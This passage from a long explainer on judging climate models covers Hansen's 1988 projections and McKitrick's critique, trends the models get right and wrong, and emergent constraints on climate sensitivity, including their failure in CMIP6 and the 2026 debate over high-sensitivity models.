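One bias in the comparison makes the modelled trends about 7% too high relative to observations. The modelled temperatures are for the air everywhere, while the observed records use water temperatures for the oceans, and the water has warmed slightly less than the air above it.

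The projections before 1988 came from energy-balance models, some little more than the equation at the start of this section. Their record is good evidence that warming follows forcing at roughly the expected rate. But their success in predicting global temperature can't support a projection of summer rainfall in a river basin, because they don't include winds or rain.

A planner who relies on this record for projections to 2100 has to assume that each further W/m² of forcing will cause about as much warming as it did between 1970 and 2017. This is more plausible than assuming that the skill of seasonal forecasts extends to 2100, since the test already involves decades of rising greenhouse gases. The ratio of warming to forcing could still change. In the simple model that Mauritsen and Roeckner fitted to their full one, λ starts at 1.65 W/m² per degree and falls by 0.04 for each degree of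 warming. That decline would make little difference by 2100, but a change in the pattern of ocean warming could make more.

### Hansen's scenarios and McKitrick's criticism

James Hansen's 1988 projections became famous through testimony to the US Congress. Scenario A assumed high emissions, Scenario C assumed drastic cuts, and Hansen and his co-authors thought Scenario B was perhaps the most plausible. Scenario B overestimated the warming that followed by about 54%. Its forcing also grew 27% faster than the best estimate of the real forcing, mostly because it assumed too much methane and too many halocarbons, a group of industrial gases. Scenario B therefore overestimated the warming per unit of forcing by about 21% (1.54/1.27 ≈ 1.21), which is within the uncertainty.

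The same model passes the test under two scenarios but fails it under Scenario C, where the correction does not work. Forcing in Scenario C hardly changed after 2000, but temperature keeps rising for a while after forcing levels off because the ocean warms slowly. The calculation divides this delayed warming by a small change in forcing, so the implied TCR is too high.

Roger Pielke Jr., who studies science policy, objected in a comment on Schmidt's post that Hansen's forecasts "ran hot". Another commenter compared Hansen to a doctor who estimates the cancer risk for patients who smoke zero, one or two packs a day. The doctor is not wrong if a patient then smokes a pack and a half. This is a fair defence of the model, but a government that had built sea defences for Scenario B would still have planned for too much warming by 2017. Someone judging a projection therefore also needs to check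 how accurate past forcing assumptions have been.

The economist Ross McKitrick made a more detailed criticism on the blog Climate Etc. The eruption of Mount Pinatubo cooled the planet in the early 1990s, near the start of the comparison, which made the later warming look steeper. When he removed the estimated effects of volcanoes and El Niño, the observed trend for 1988–2017 fell from 0.20 to 0.15°C per decade. Scenario B's trend of 0.28°C per decade was significantly above the adjusted figure, and only Scenario C's trend of 0.12°C still matched the observations.

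That comparison doesn't account for the excess forcing in Scenario B. It is also uneven, because McKitrick left in the volcanic eruptions that Scenarios B and C included. His own test found no significant difference between the original and adjusted trends. If the adjusted trend is right, however, the forcing error explains much less of the excess warming in Scenario B. The scenario would have warmed 1.87 times as fast as the planet, and dividing by 1.27 to correct for the forcing would still leave its trend 47% too high.

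McKitrick also questions the statistics behind implied TCR. In his analysis, temperature fluctuates around a steady trend, while forcing drifts without returning to one. Fitting a line between two such series can give an estimate that looks more precise than it is. When he used year-to-year changes instead, the ranges for the observed TCR included zero, negative numbers and implausibly high values. He accepts that the models' values do not differ significantly from the observed ones, but thinks the records are too short for this to mean much.

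Year-to-year changes are mostly noise, though, and McKitrick admits that using them discards a lot of information. Physics also gives a reason to expect temperature to follow forcing, so the fitted line is more than a coincidence between two rising series. His objection suggests that the true uncertainty may be larger than Hausfather and colleagues estimated, which would make their test easier to pass than it seemed, but it doesn't show that the models were too sensitive.

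He also worries that internal variability added to the warming between the late 1970s and 2008. If it did, models that attributed all of that warming to greenhouse gases would have needed too high a sensitivity to match it. The global average alone isn't enough to settle this, and the pattern of warming across the oceans is one place to look for more evidence.

### Trends that models get right and wrong

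*Confronting Earth System Model trends with observations* (Simpson, Shaw and colleagues, 2025) reviewed how well climate models reproduce trends in 27 features of the climate and sorted them into four classes.

| Class | Meaning | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | Most models get the direction and size right | 10 | Global temperature, Arctic warming, total water vapour |
| Partial success | Right direction, wrong size | 7 | Rainfall contrast between wet and dry parts of the tropics |
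| Discrepancy | Models and observations disagree | 6 | Tropical Pacific temperatures, humidity in dry regions, summer heat in western and central Europe |
| Uncertain | Poor observations, too much noise or doubts about the reasons for a match | 4 | Winter cooling in central Eurasia |

These numbers are not a success rate for climate models in general. Simpson and colleagues point out that discrepancies are probably easier to publish than successes, and that researchers who check enough variables and regions will find some mismatches by chance.

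The most prominent discrepancy is in the tropical Pacific, where the west is normally warmer than the east. Most models respond to greenhouse gases by warming the east more, which reduces the contrast. But between 1979 and 2023 the contrast increased. Simpson and colleagues compared 495 model runs with 200 versions of an observational record, which allow for measurement error. Only one run had a trend as large as the average of the 200 versions, and only 20 had a trend larger than the smallest. They were right to use individual runs, because the real climate is a single history that includes internal variability. But internal variability as large as the models produce would rarely explain the observed trend.

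This error also complicates the models' success with global temperature. Models that warm the eastern Pacific more tend to warm the whole planet more. The actual eastern Pacific has warmed only a little, but the planet has warmed more than that relation would predict. A model with the right global trend therefore tends to have too much warming in the eastern Pacific and too little elsewhere. This is another pair of compensating errors, and it makes it harder to justify dropping models merely because they warm too fast.

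Models also simulate surface warming and shrinking sea ice in the Southern Ocean since 1979. In reality, the surface cooled slightly, and the ice expanded before declining rapidly in recent years. The Southern Ocean and Pacific problems may be connected, since cooling the Southern Ocean in model experiments also cools the Pacific nearer the equator.

Some apparent discrepancies between models and observations come from errors in the comparison. One study reported that the coldest days of the year were getting colder across the northern mid-latitudes, a trend that models did not reproduce. Researchers later discovered that the number of weather stations had fallen in the warmer, southern part of the region. Once they allowed for this, the observations showed slight warming, well within the models' range. Errors in the forcing data supplied to models can also cause discrepancies. CMIP6 models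 captured a weakening of northern hemisphere summer storms that CMIP5 models had missed, possibly because CMIP6 supplied different aerosol data.

Agreement can be just as misleading. CMIP5 models lost too little Arctic sea ice for a given amount of warming. They appeared to reproduce the ice's decline, but only the runs with too much global warming lost ice as fast as the real Arctic.

### Where the work stood in 2026

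The tropical Pacific was still the main concern in June 2026, when CMIP (2026) summarised a conference session on historical trends. Many models have a false second rain band in the south-eastern Pacific, and Robb Jnglin Wills proposed at the session that this may be a cause of the problem, because it may stop the influence of cooler water at higher latitudes from reaching the tropics. The American model CAM2 already had a split rain belt in its five-day forecasts, so if Wills is right, a short forecast can reveal a fault that also spoils trends over decades.

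Models with finer grids tend to have a weaker false rain band, and some also have more realistic Pacific trends. Researchers in one project used cells of about 0.1° in the ocean and 0.25° in the atmosphere, and the model's sea-level trends improved considerably. Only a few centres have run models this fine, so it is too early to say whether the improvement is general.

Compensating errors may also affect one of the successes. According to CMIP, Chad Thackeray reported that models broadly reproduce the observed increase in extreme rainfall when they simulate the oceans too. When researchers supply observed sea temperatures instead, the models tend to underestimate the increase. Observed temperatures should make a sound model more accurate, so errors in the simulated oceans may have contributed to the original match.

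*Fresh Eyes on CMIP Model Biases*, a July 2026 preprint by Brown, Bischof and colleagues, finds that errors in sea surface temperature have persisted through successive rounds of CMIP. For CMIP7, modellers have built a shared system for quickly comparing new models with observations. In a survey of 47 people to decide what the system should check, historical changes ranked highest among the measures of the Earth system as a whole. Until the new models have been tested this way, a planner in a region whose rainfall depends on the tropical Pacific should not assume the real outcome will fall within the range of existing projections.

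## Narrowing projections with emergent constraints

Climate models that simulate the past century about equally well can still give different projections for the next one. Modelling centres have built a few dozen full climate models with different parametrizations. According to the review *Emergent constraints on climate sensitivities* (2020), these differences make the models' projections diverge even under the same forcing. Equilibrium climate sensitivity (ECS) ranges from 2.1 to 4.7°C in CMIP5 models and from 1.8 to 5.6°C in CMIP6 models.

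An emergent constraint uses the disagreement among climate models to narrow projections. Researchers look for something observable today that correlates across the models with a future quantity such as ECS. They then measure it in the real world and use the relation to estimate the future quantity. Climate scientists call the relation "emergent" because it can't be found by studying a single model. The estimate relies on the assumption that the real climate follows the same relation as the models.

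### Snow in spring and snow in a warmer century

The premise is easiest to accept when the present and future quantities are almost the same. Snow reflects much more sunlight than bare ground, so when warming melts snow, the ground absorbs more sunlight and warms further. This is called the snow-albedo feedback. Models disagree about how strong it will be over the coming century, but a very similar feedback occurs every spring, when northern snow retreats.

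Hall and Qu published one of the first emergent constraints in 2006. *Theoretical foundations of emergent constraints* (Williamson, Cox and Nijsse, 2018) describes how Hall and Qu related the strength of the snow-albedo feedback in each model's seasonal cycle to its strength in that model's projections. Satellites can measure the seasonal feedback, so researchers can use the relation to estimate the future one. The premise that the relation will hold could still fail, for example if forests spread over ground that is now open, but it requires much less of the models than most other premises do.

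It has also held up in models that did not exist in 2006. Thackeray, Hall and colleagues (2022), in *Assessing Prior Emergent Constraints on Surface Albedo Feedback in CMIP6*, found that the relation for snow was as strong in CMIP6 as in earlier rounds. A similar relation for sea ice also held but was slightly weaker.

### From a scatter of models to a range

Most emergent constraints have a more ambitious target, usually ECS. Schlund, Lauer and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent constraints on equilibrium climate sensitivity in CMIP5*, set out the standard calculation:

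1. For each model $m$, researchers calculate the observable quantity $x_m$ from a simulation of the recent past.
2. They estimate the model's ECS, $y_m$. Running a full model to equilibrium would take thousands of simulated years, so they quadruple carbon dioxide, run 150 years and plot the heat still entering the planet against the warming. They extend the line to the point where no more heat enters, and halve that warming to get the value for a doubling. The result is typically about 6% too low.
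3. They fit a straight line through the models, $\hat{y}=a+bx$, and measure how widely the $M$ models scatter around it:

$$s^2=\frac{1}{M-2}\sum_{m=1}^{M}(y_m-\hat{y}_m)^2$$

4. They insert the real-world value of $x$ into the line. The standard error of the prediction is $\sigma_{\hat{y}}$, where $\bar{x}$ is the average over the models:

$$\sigma_{\hat{y}}^2(x)=s^2\left[1+\frac{1}{M}+\frac{(x-\bar{x})^2}{\sum_m(x_m-\bar{x})^2}\right]$$

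5. They widen the result to allow for error in the observation itself.

The 1 in the brackets allows for the scatter of individual models, and the 1/M allows for uncertainty about the height of the line. The last term allows for uncertainty about the line's slope, which matters more if the real world is far from the average model.

Here is an invented example with five models.

| Model | x | ECS (°C) | ECS on the fitted line (°C) |
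|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2.1 | 2.14 |
| B | 2 | 2.9 | 2.72 |
| C | 3 | 3.0 | 3.30 |
| D | 4 | 4.1 | 3.88 |
| E | 5 | 4.4 | 4.46 |

The line is $\hat{y}=1.56+0.58x$, and $s$ is 0.24°C. If observers measure $x$ as 2.5 with no error, the line gives an ECS of 3.0°C with a standard error of 0.24 × √(1 + 1/5 + 0.25/10), or 0.27°C. This is much more precise than the models' range of 2.1 to 4.4°C. If the measurement has a standard error of 0.5, the standard error in ECS grows to about 0.4°C, but the estimate is still useful.

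Now suppose two centres release new models. Both have $x=2.5$, the observed value, but their ECS values are 5.2 and 5.5°C because they include a feedback that was weak or missing in the older models. Repeating the calculation with all seven models gives 3.7 ± 1.3°C. The line now accounts for 19% of the variance in ECS, down from 95%.

The original calculation did not show this risk, because its error of 0.27°C came from the scatter of five models whose ECS depended on one feedback, which $x$ happened to measure well. The new models lie more than eight times that error above the original estimate. If the real climate has the new feedback too, the original constraint was badly wrong, even though its close fit made it look trustworthy.

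The calculation treats the real climate as one more model, scattered around the line like the rest. Williamson and Sansom (2019) argue in *How Are Emergent Constraints Quantifying Uncertainty and What Do They Leave Behind?* that the usual methods rest on strong statistical assumptions that are hard to defend and lead researchers to understate the uncertainty.

### When models are near copies of each other

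The calculation also treats the models as independent, an assumption that Schlund and colleagues adopt from earlier studies and acknowledge is false. Some centres contribute several versions of one model, and different centres share components and code.

Shared code can make a weak relation look strong. To judge whether a correlation $r$ could be due to chance, researchers usually calculate

$$t=\frac{r\sqrt{M-2}}{\sqrt{1-r^2}}$$

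With five models and a correlation of 0.7, $t$ is 1.7, and chance would produce a correlation at least this strong about 19% of the time. Entering each model twice under different names leaves the correlation at 0.7 but raises $t$ to 2.8. The calculated probability of getting such a correlation by chance then falls to about 2%, although the copies add no information about the climate. Real models are seldom exact copies, so the effect is smaller in practice, but similarities between models still make the correlation look more significant than it is.

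### Searching through 41,741 candidates

A climate model produces so many quantities that, with only a few dozen models to compare, some quantities will correlate with ECS by chance. Caldwell, Bretherton and colleagues (2014), in *Statistical significance of climate sensitivity predictors obtained by data mining*, searched for such correlations to test whether they were meaningful. They took 48 variables from 28 CMIP5 models and calculated averages, year-to-year variations and seasonal cycles for different latitudes, seasons and heights. They then correlated each of the resulting 41,741 candidates with ECS and counted the correlations stronger than 0.7.

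The number of strong correlations at first looked significant, because fewer than 5% of trials with random numbers in place of the ECS values produced as many. But the random numbers were independent from one model to the next, whereas similar models tend to have similar ECS values. The comparison therefore underestimated how often chance would produce a strong correlation among related models.

Caldwell and colleagues tested how much this mattered by removing the most similar models one at a time. The number of strong correlations hardly changed until they had removed four, which suggested that the 28 models were equivalent to about 24 independent ones. They then built statistically independent combinations of the models and repeated the test on those. The number of strong correlations was no longer significant, however many independent models they assumed, so chance could explain all 41,741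 relations.

Some of the relations may still be real. A single aspect of today's climate probably explains only a small part of the differences in ECS, so a real relation may be weak, and a search for the strongest correlations will miss it. An ordinary significance test is enough when physical reasoning leads researchers to test one particular relation, but it is far too lenient when they find the correlation first and explain it afterwards.

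### Whether a constraint works for the stated reason

Scientists can also search many relations collectively without meaning to. If five teams each test one useless quantity at the 5% level, the chance that at least one gets a significant result is 23%, and that team is the most likely to publish. Caldwell, Zelinka and Klein therefore examined 19 published constraints on ECS in *Evaluating Emergent Constraints on Equilibrium Climate Sensitivity* (2017).

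Researchers had proposed five emergent constraints on ECS before CMIP5 data were available, so CMIP5 was a new test. The only one that passed, which Volodin proposed in 2008, uses the difference in cloud cover between the tropics and the southern mid-latitudes. Another used the difference in temperature between summer and winter, and its correlation with ECS was −0.36 in CMIP3 and +0.35 in CMIP5. Two others used humidity in parts of the tropics chosen because the correlation was highest there in CMIP3. In CMIP5 those correlations were very weak.

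For all 19, Caldwell, Zelinka and Klein also asked which physical processes produced the correlation. They wrote each model's ECS as approximately a sum of terms $T_j$, one for the forcing and one for each feedback, such as clouds, water vapour or snow and ice. The correlation between a quantity $X$ and ECS then splits into parts:

$$\text{corr}(X,\text{ECS})=\sum_j\frac{\sigma(T_j)}{\sigma(\text{ECS})}\,\text{corr}(X,T_j)$$

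Here σ is the standard deviation across models. If $X$ predicts ECS because it shows how low clouds respond to warming, most of the correlation should come from the term for sunlight reflected by clouds. If it comes from a mixture of other terms, that explanation is doubtful even if the correlation is strong. As a rough rule, they wanted the main term to contribute at least twice as much as any other.

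The proposed explanation held up for 4 of the 19 constraints. Six others looked doubtful because the correlation came from unexpected sources or depended on the choice of models, and another six had no testable explanation. The four that held up all implied a fairly high ECS, but agreement between constraints is weaker evidence than it seems because some of them probably measure the same thing. Caldwell, Zelinka and Klein compared the constraints in pairs and found 64 significantly correlated pairs, compared with about 15 expected by chance.

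Volodin based his constraint on the idea that clouds will thin as the climate warms, just as they thin towards the warmer equator. Caldwell, Zelinka and Klein call this logic dubious, because winds also control where clouds form. Yet it was the only older constraint that worked on new models. A good explanation and success on new models are therefore separate evidence, since a constraint can have either without the other.

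A small sample of models can make a constraint look stronger or weaker than it is. Caldwell, Zelinka and Klein at first left out some CMIP5 models for which one step of their calculation was inaccurate. When they put those models back, 17 constraints hardly changed, but one correlation weakened from −0.63 to −0.29 and another rose from 0.05 to 0.38. Some constraints may have failed their tests just because of which models were available.

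### Eleven constraints meet new models

CMIP6 provided a larger test. Schlund and colleagues took 11 published constraints, none derived from CMIP6 models, and calculated each separately for CMIP5 and CMIP6. For five of them, the table shows the share of the variance in ECS that each explains and the resulting 66% range.

| Observed quantity | Variance explained, CMIP5 | Variance explained, CMIP6 | ECS from CMIP5 (°C) | ECS from CMIP6 (°C) |
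|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response of tropical low clouds' reflectivity to sea temperature | 38% | 12% | 3.72 ± 0.59 | 4.32 ± 1.07 |
| Year-to-year variability of global temperature | 31% | 1% | 3.03 ± 0.73 | 3.71 ± 1.09 |
| Excess rain in the south-eastern tropical Pacific | 33% | Under 1% | 3.87 ± 0.67 | 3.84 ± 1.09 |
| Cloud cover in the tropics compared with southern mid-latitudes | 38% | 18% | 3.74 ± 0.64 | 4.21 ± 1.04 |
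| Seasonal response of low marine clouds to sea temperature | 5% | 62% | 3.35 ± 0.74 | 3.79 ± 0.67 |

On average, the ranges were 51% wider in CMIP6 and the best estimates 12% higher. Of the 11 relations, eight were significant at the 5% level in CMIP5 and five in CMIP6. One relation, based on errors in tropical humidity, changed direction. Five significant relations are still more than chance would produce, so some of the constraints probably contain real information, but nearly all contain less than first thought.

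The constraint based on rain in the south-eastern Pacific uses the false second rain band that models produce there. The same band appeared in CAM2's five-day forecasts and may be connected to errors in Pacific trends. This fault may well make regional projections worse, but in CMIP6 its size barely helps predict a model's ECS.

The last row of the table is the exception. The original study of low marine clouds found a good relation, and so did Schlund and colleagues when they used nearly the same CMIP5 models, 15 in all, among which it explained 38% of the variance. Adding 11 more CMIP5 models cut this to 5%, but in CMIP6 the same relation was the best of all. Someone judging the relation on CMIP5 alone could have accepted or rejected it, depending on which models they included.

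Some of the lost relations may have been coincidences, as the data-mining results suggest. There is also a physical explanation, which closely resembles the invented example. In CMIP5, models disagreed about ECS mainly because they disagreed about low clouds over subtropical oceans, and many constraints rely on measurements of those clouds. In CMIP6, changes in clouds over the Southern Ocean account for part of the high ECS in the most sensitive models.

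The climate scientist Nick Lutsko had suggested this several months earlier. In his blog post *Do Cloud-Based Emergent Constraints on Climate Sensitivity Fail in CMIP6?* (2020), he divided the world into 5° by 5° boxes and measured how clouds in each box varied with the local surface temperature. Across 18 CMIP5 models, this measure was closely related to ECS in some regions, especially near Hawaii. In CMIP6 the relationship in those regions disappeared. Lutsko proposed that CMIP6 might contain three groups of models: some with low sensitivity, some with high sensitivity because of subtropical clouds, and some with high sensitivity because of Southern Ocean clouds. Observing only one kind of cloud can't separate all three. He guessed that other cloud-based constraints would also do worse in CMIP6, and most of those that Schlund and colleagues tested did.

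Better models can therefore weaken a constraint. If the older models left out processes that matter in the real climate, their results were too similar and the CMIP5 ranges were too narrow. The wider CMIP6 ranges are less useful to a planner but may better reflect the real uncertainty. A constraint could also disappear if every centre adjusted its model to match the observation, because the models would no longer differ in $x$ and there would be no line to fit. Caldwell, Zelinka and Klein consider this possible in principle but unlikely for the constraints they studied.

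### A constraint that began with a theory

Most of these researchers found a correlation and then looked for a reason. In 2018, Peter Cox, Chris Huntingford and Mark Williamson instead derived a relation between ECS and the variability of global temperature from a simple theory, and then checked whether climate models followed it.

The theory treats the planet as a single box with heat capacity $C$. Random weather, $Q(t)$, keeps adding and removing heat, and the box loses an extra $\lambda T$ whenever it is $T$ degrees warmer than normal:

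$$C\frac{dT}{dt}=Q(t)-\lambda T$$

If λ is small, the box is slow to return to normal, so its temperature fluctuations are larger and last longer. A small λ also means a high ECS. Let $\sigma_Q$ be the strength of the random heating, $\sigma_T$ the standard deviation of the yearly temperature, and α the correlation between one year's temperature and the next. With time in years, the theory gives

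$$\sigma_T^2=\frac{\sigma_Q^2}{2\lambda C},\qquad \alpha=e^{-\lambda/C}$$

Nobody knows the right $C$ exactly, but it cancels if we combine the two:

$$\Psi=\frac{\sigma_T}{\sqrt{-\ln\alpha}}=\frac{\sigma_Q}{\sqrt{2}\,\lambda}$$

ECS is the forcing from doubled carbon dioxide, $F_{2\times}$, divided by λ, so

$$\text{ECS}=\sqrt{2}\,\frac{F_{2\times}}{\sigma_Q}\,\Psi$$

Anyone with a long temperature record can calculate Ψ. With $F_{2\times}=3.9$ and $\sigma_Q=0.25$, a planet with λ = 1.3 has an ECS of 3.0°C and a Ψ of 0.14, while one with λ = 0.8 has an ECS of 4.9°C and a Ψ of 0.22. This is another case of the link between internal variability and forced response that Christensen and Berner used to defend seasonal forecasts as a test.

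Cox and his co-authors calculated Ψ for 16 CMIP5 models over 1880–2016, after subtracting the trend within a moving 55-year window. They used one model from each centre to limit near copies. The correlation between Ψ and ECS was 0.77. Combined with the observed temperatures, this relation gave an ECS of 2.8 ± 0.6°C (a 66% range). The IPCC's likely range at the time was 1.5 to 4.5°C.

### Objections and replies

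Three groups published comments. Rypdal and colleagues questioned the single-box model, which has no deep ocean and is therefore known to reproduce temperature poorly over long periods. Williamson, Cox and Nijsse responded by deriving the relation for two more realistic models, one with a second box for the deep ocean and one in which heat diffuses downwards. ECS was no longer exactly proportional to Ψ, but it was very nearly so for settings that match CMIP5 models, because Ψ mostly reflects the fast part of the planet's response, which takes about four years, while the deep ocean takes centuries to respond. Schlund and colleagues, however, cite a 2020 analysis by Annan and colleagues in which the linear relation failed once the model included a deep ocean.

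The other two groups, led by Brown and Po-Chedley, showed that subtracting a trend does not remove all the effects of outside forcing, such as volcanic eruptions. When they removed these effects more carefully, the relation became slightly weaker. Cox and his co-authors agreed but replied that the leftover forcing helps, because every model simulates roughly the same eruptions and more sensitive models respond more strongly, so Ψ still ranks them by sensitivity. This is a reasonable defence of the correlation, but it weakens the link to the theory, which was about a planet's response to random weather.

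Caldwell, Zelinka and Klein also found that most of the correlation came from sunlight reflected by clouds, although clouds do not appear in the theory. A constraint that seemed to cover every feedback at once may therefore have depended heavily on the one that changed most in CMIP6 models.

### Why it failed in CMIP6

The relation almost vanished in CMIP6. Williamson and Cox, with Huntingford and Nijsse, tested their own constraint in *Testing the assumptions in emergent constraints* (2024). The correlation between Ψ and ECS was 0.66 in 15 CMIP5 models and 0.31 in 33 CMIP6 models. Many models have several historical runs that differ only in internal variability. When the researchers picked one run per model at random, the CMIP6 correlation averaged 0.18, so even 0.31 was somewhat lucky. In CMIP5, random picks gave correlations from 0.14 to 0.82, although values near either end were rare.

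They blame the assumption that $\sigma_Q$, the strength of the random heating, is unrelated to ECS. This was true in CMIP5, where the correlation between them was −0.09, but in CMIP6 it was −0.58, so more sensitive models tended to have weaker random heating. In the example above, reducing $\sigma_Q$ from 0.25 to 0.154 on the more sensitive planet would lower its Ψ from 0.22 to 0.14. The two planets would then have the same Ψ despite having ECS values of 3.0 and 4.9°C.

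Williamson and colleagues divided Ψ by each model's own $\sigma_Q$ and recovered a strong relation with ECS in both rounds. They conclude that the theory is sound and that only the assumption failed.

Their evidence for this is weaker than it looks, because they had no independent measurement of $\sigma_Q$. They calculated it from the theory's own formula, as $\sigma_T\sqrt{2\lambda C}$. Dividing Ψ by this cancels $\sigma_T$ and leaves λ, which they had estimated from the same simulations that supplied ECS, so part of the recovered relation is built in. The formula would also tend to give sensitive models a low $\sigma_Q$ if temperature variability in CMIP6 were unrelated to ECS for some other reason.

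In a further test, they made a one-box copy of each climate model and gave every copy the same $\sigma_Q$. The copies of CMIP5 models reproduced the correlation found in the full models, but the copies of CMIP6 models gave a much higher one. When each copy had its own $\sigma_Q$, the copies matched the full models reasonably well in both rounds. Differences in $\sigma_Q$ could therefore explain the failure, but the values came from the same formula, so the test does not rule out other explanations.

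The diagnosis doesn't make the constraint usable for estimating ECS, because nobody knows how to measure $\sigma_Q$ for the real planet. Williamson and colleagues say they cannot offer a constraint based on CMIP6. The 2018 estimate of 2.8°C is close to the IPCC's later best estimate of 3°C, but that agreement doesn't make the argument behind the estimate sound.

The theory did make the failure easier to investigate, because it came with a list of assumptions to check. Williamson and colleagues point out that many of the other constraints in the CMIP6 test have no simple theory behind them, so it would be hard to find out whether they failed for a similar reason. They recommend basing emergent constraints on theories that can be tested and shown to be wrong.

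### Errors that every model shares

Testing a constraint on new models can expose an accidental correlation or a feedback that the old models left out, but not an error that the old and new models share. Suppose every model in every round lacks a process that reduces λ by 0.3 W/m² per degree. A constraint might then give λ = 1.3 and an ECS of 3.0°C with a small estimated error, and it might hold in each new round of models, even though the real λ is 1.0 and the real ECS is 3.9°C.

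Schlund and colleagues likewise say that a constraint that depends on a single process will be biased if the models as a group omit or misrepresent another process. One such error is the tropical Pacific trend, which nearly all models get wrong. Because the pattern of ocean warming affects clouds, a relation between clouds and ECS could be tight across those models and still not hold for the real planet.

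Combining several constraints can reduce dependence on any one process. Schlund and colleagues favour this approach, and cite a study by Bretherton and Caldwell that combined constraints from CMIP3 and CMIP5 and obtained a narrower range. This guards against a fault in one constraint, but not against a feedback missing from both rounds of models. Constraints based on past warming may be less vulnerable to missing feedbacks, since warming reflects all the feedbacks together, but they depend on uncertain estimates of past forcing.

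Schlund and colleagues also suggest treating a constraint on a process as evidence about that process rather than about ECS. On this view, measurements of subtropical clouds can show which models simulate those clouds well, even though other clouds may determine how much the planet warms. The snow constraint is already used this way, which is probably one reason it has lasted.

But knowing one process well may not narrow the overall projection much. Thackeray and colleagues put the feedback from northern snow and sea ice in CMIP6 models at 0.25 ± 0.05 W/m² per degree. If λ is 1.3, changing it by 0.05 changes ECS by only about 0.1°C, so even a perfect constraint on this feedback would leave most of the uncertainty in global warming. The constraint could be more useful to someone planning for northern regions, where melting snow affects the local temperature directly. It also gives modellers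 something specific to fix. The spread in the seasonal feedback has hardly narrowed since CMIP5, and Thackeray and colleagues trace this to a few models that simulate snow cover, surface reflectivity or ice thickness poorly.

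## Choosing models by their fit to recent trends

Most constraints based on clouds or temperature variability weakened when researchers applied them to CMIP6. Past warming is more directly connected to future warming, because a model that has warmed quickly under rising greenhouse gases will probably keep doing so. Climate scientists used this connection to decide what to do about CMIP6's "hot models", which warm faster than seemed consistent with the observed record. By August 2026 that decision was in dispute.

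### The case against the hot models

*Emergent constraints on climate sensitivity and recent record-breaking warm years* (Boardman, Clarke and colleagues, 2026) lists 31 CMIP6 models with a transient climate response (TCR) of 1.33 to 2.79°C. The formula for implied TCR, which helped to score old projections, divides warming by forcing, so if all models had the same forcing, their TCR would be proportional to their past warming. Researchers therefore use past warming as an emergent constraint on TCR. They usually measure it from about 1975 or 1980, because aerosol pollution had stopped growing by then and greenhouse gases dominate the forcing since.

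Tokarska and colleagues (2020) applied this method to the warming from 1981 to 2017, and Nijsse, Cox and Williamson (2020) applied it to 1975–2019. Both groups got a TCR of about 1.7°C. In its 2021 report, the IPCC combined such constraints with other evidence and concluded that TCR was very likely between 1.2 and 2.4°C, with a best estimate of 1.8°C. Six of the 31 models have a TCR above that range, and none have one below it.

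In 2022 Hausfather, who had led the review of old projections, and several co-authors advised against averaging all the CMIP6 models equally. The 31 models' average TCR is 1.97°C, but without the six hottest it falls to 1.81°C, almost exactly the IPCC's best estimate.

However, a model's past warming is only a rough guide to its TCR. In the runs that Boardman and colleagues used, NorESM2-LM, CESM2 and EC-Earth3-Veg all warmed by about 0.8°C between 1975 and 2019, but their TCRs are 1.48, 2.06 and 2.62°C. Someone choosing models by past warming would therefore treat all three alike, even though the IPCC's TCR range would exclude EC-Earth3-Veg.

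### Removing natural variability from the record

In August 2026, Aris reported in *The world is on track to warm 25% more than the official projections say* that the discarded models "were right". The study behind the report, *Recent Temperature and Energy Imbalance Trends Point to Higher Estimates of Future Warming* (Gyuleva, Fischer and colleagues, 2026), makes the more modest claim that the high-sensitivity models are becoming harder to exclude entirely.

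Gyuleva and colleagues suspected that internal variability had slowed the observed warming. In recent decades the Pacific has often resembled La Niña, the cool counterpart of El Niño. They estimated the effect in four steps:

1. They took several runs of each climate model and subtracted the average of the runs from each one. What remained was that run's internal variability.
2. They trained a regression to predict each year's global fluctuation from a map of that year's surface temperatures.
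3. They applied the regression to maps of observed temperatures.
4. They subtracted the predicted fluctuations from the observed global temperature.

By this estimate, variability reduced the warming trend by 0.026°C per decade over 1981–2014, a period Tokarska and colleagues had also used. Correcting for this raises the estimated TCR by 0.21°C, and extending the record to 2024 raises it further. Gyuleva and colleagues conclude that TCR estimates constrained by trends ending in 2014 were about 0.3°C too low.

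Yet their corrected estimate for 1981–2024 is 1.8°C, the same as the IPCC's. Boardman and colleagues, who did no filtering, estimated 1.81°C using data up to 2024 and 1.76°C using data up to 2019. They conclude that limiting warming to below 2°C is still feasible. So even with the record years 2023 and 2024, the temperature record since about 1980 gives little reason to revise the IPCC's estimate. The higher estimates come from satellites and from using only the years since 2001, which gives 2.0°C after filtering.

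### Sunlight absorbed and heat emitted

Satellites in the CERES programme measure how much sunlight the planet absorbs and how much heat it emits. The difference is the energy imbalance, N in the earlier equations. It averaged 0.79 W/m² over 2006–18 and 1.12 W/m² over 2013–25, according to Carbon Brief's *How a record-high 'energy imbalance' is driving global warming*. The imbalance has grown more slowly in most climate models.

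The separate trends in absorbed sunlight and emitted heat distinguish sensitive models from insensitive ones, but the trend in the imbalance between them does not. Suppose that in model A absorbed sunlight rises by 0.4 W/m² per decade and emitted heat by 0.1, while in model B they rise by 0.9 and 0.6. The imbalance grows by 0.3 W/m² per decade in both. But model B is warming faster, so it loses more ice and reflective cloud, which increases the sunlight it absorbs, and its warmer surface emits more heat.

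In *Constraints on low climate sensitivity models*, Myhre reports that models with an ECS below 2.5°C fail to reproduce the satellite trends for 2001–2023, mainly because their absorbed sunlight rises too little. Many high-sensitivity models do well. Past warming is a less independent test, because modellers often tune their models, directly or indirectly, to the temperature record. They often tune to the total imbalance too, but Gyuleva and colleagues know of no systematic tuning to the separate trends in sunlight and heat.

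Gyuleva and colleagues used the two trends together as an emergent constraint on TCR. The result disagreed sharply with their constraint from unfiltered temperatures.

| Evidence | Best estimate of TCR (°C) | 90% range (°C) |
|---|---|---|
| IPCC, several kinds of evidence | 1.8 | 1.2–2.4 |
| Warming, 1975–2024 (Boardman and colleagues) | 1.8 | 1.3–2.3 |
| Warming, 1981–2024, unfiltered (Gyuleva and colleagues) | 1.7 | 1.2–2.2 |
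| Sunlight and heat, 2001–2024, unfiltered (Gyuleva and colleagues) | 2.4 | 1.8–3.0 |

No model matched both the temperature trend and the satellite trends, and removing variability did not help. When Gyuleva and colleagues used 2001–2024 for both trends, one family of models matched both. The researchers think the real climate may have shifted towards faster warming, but they also suspect that the models share an error.

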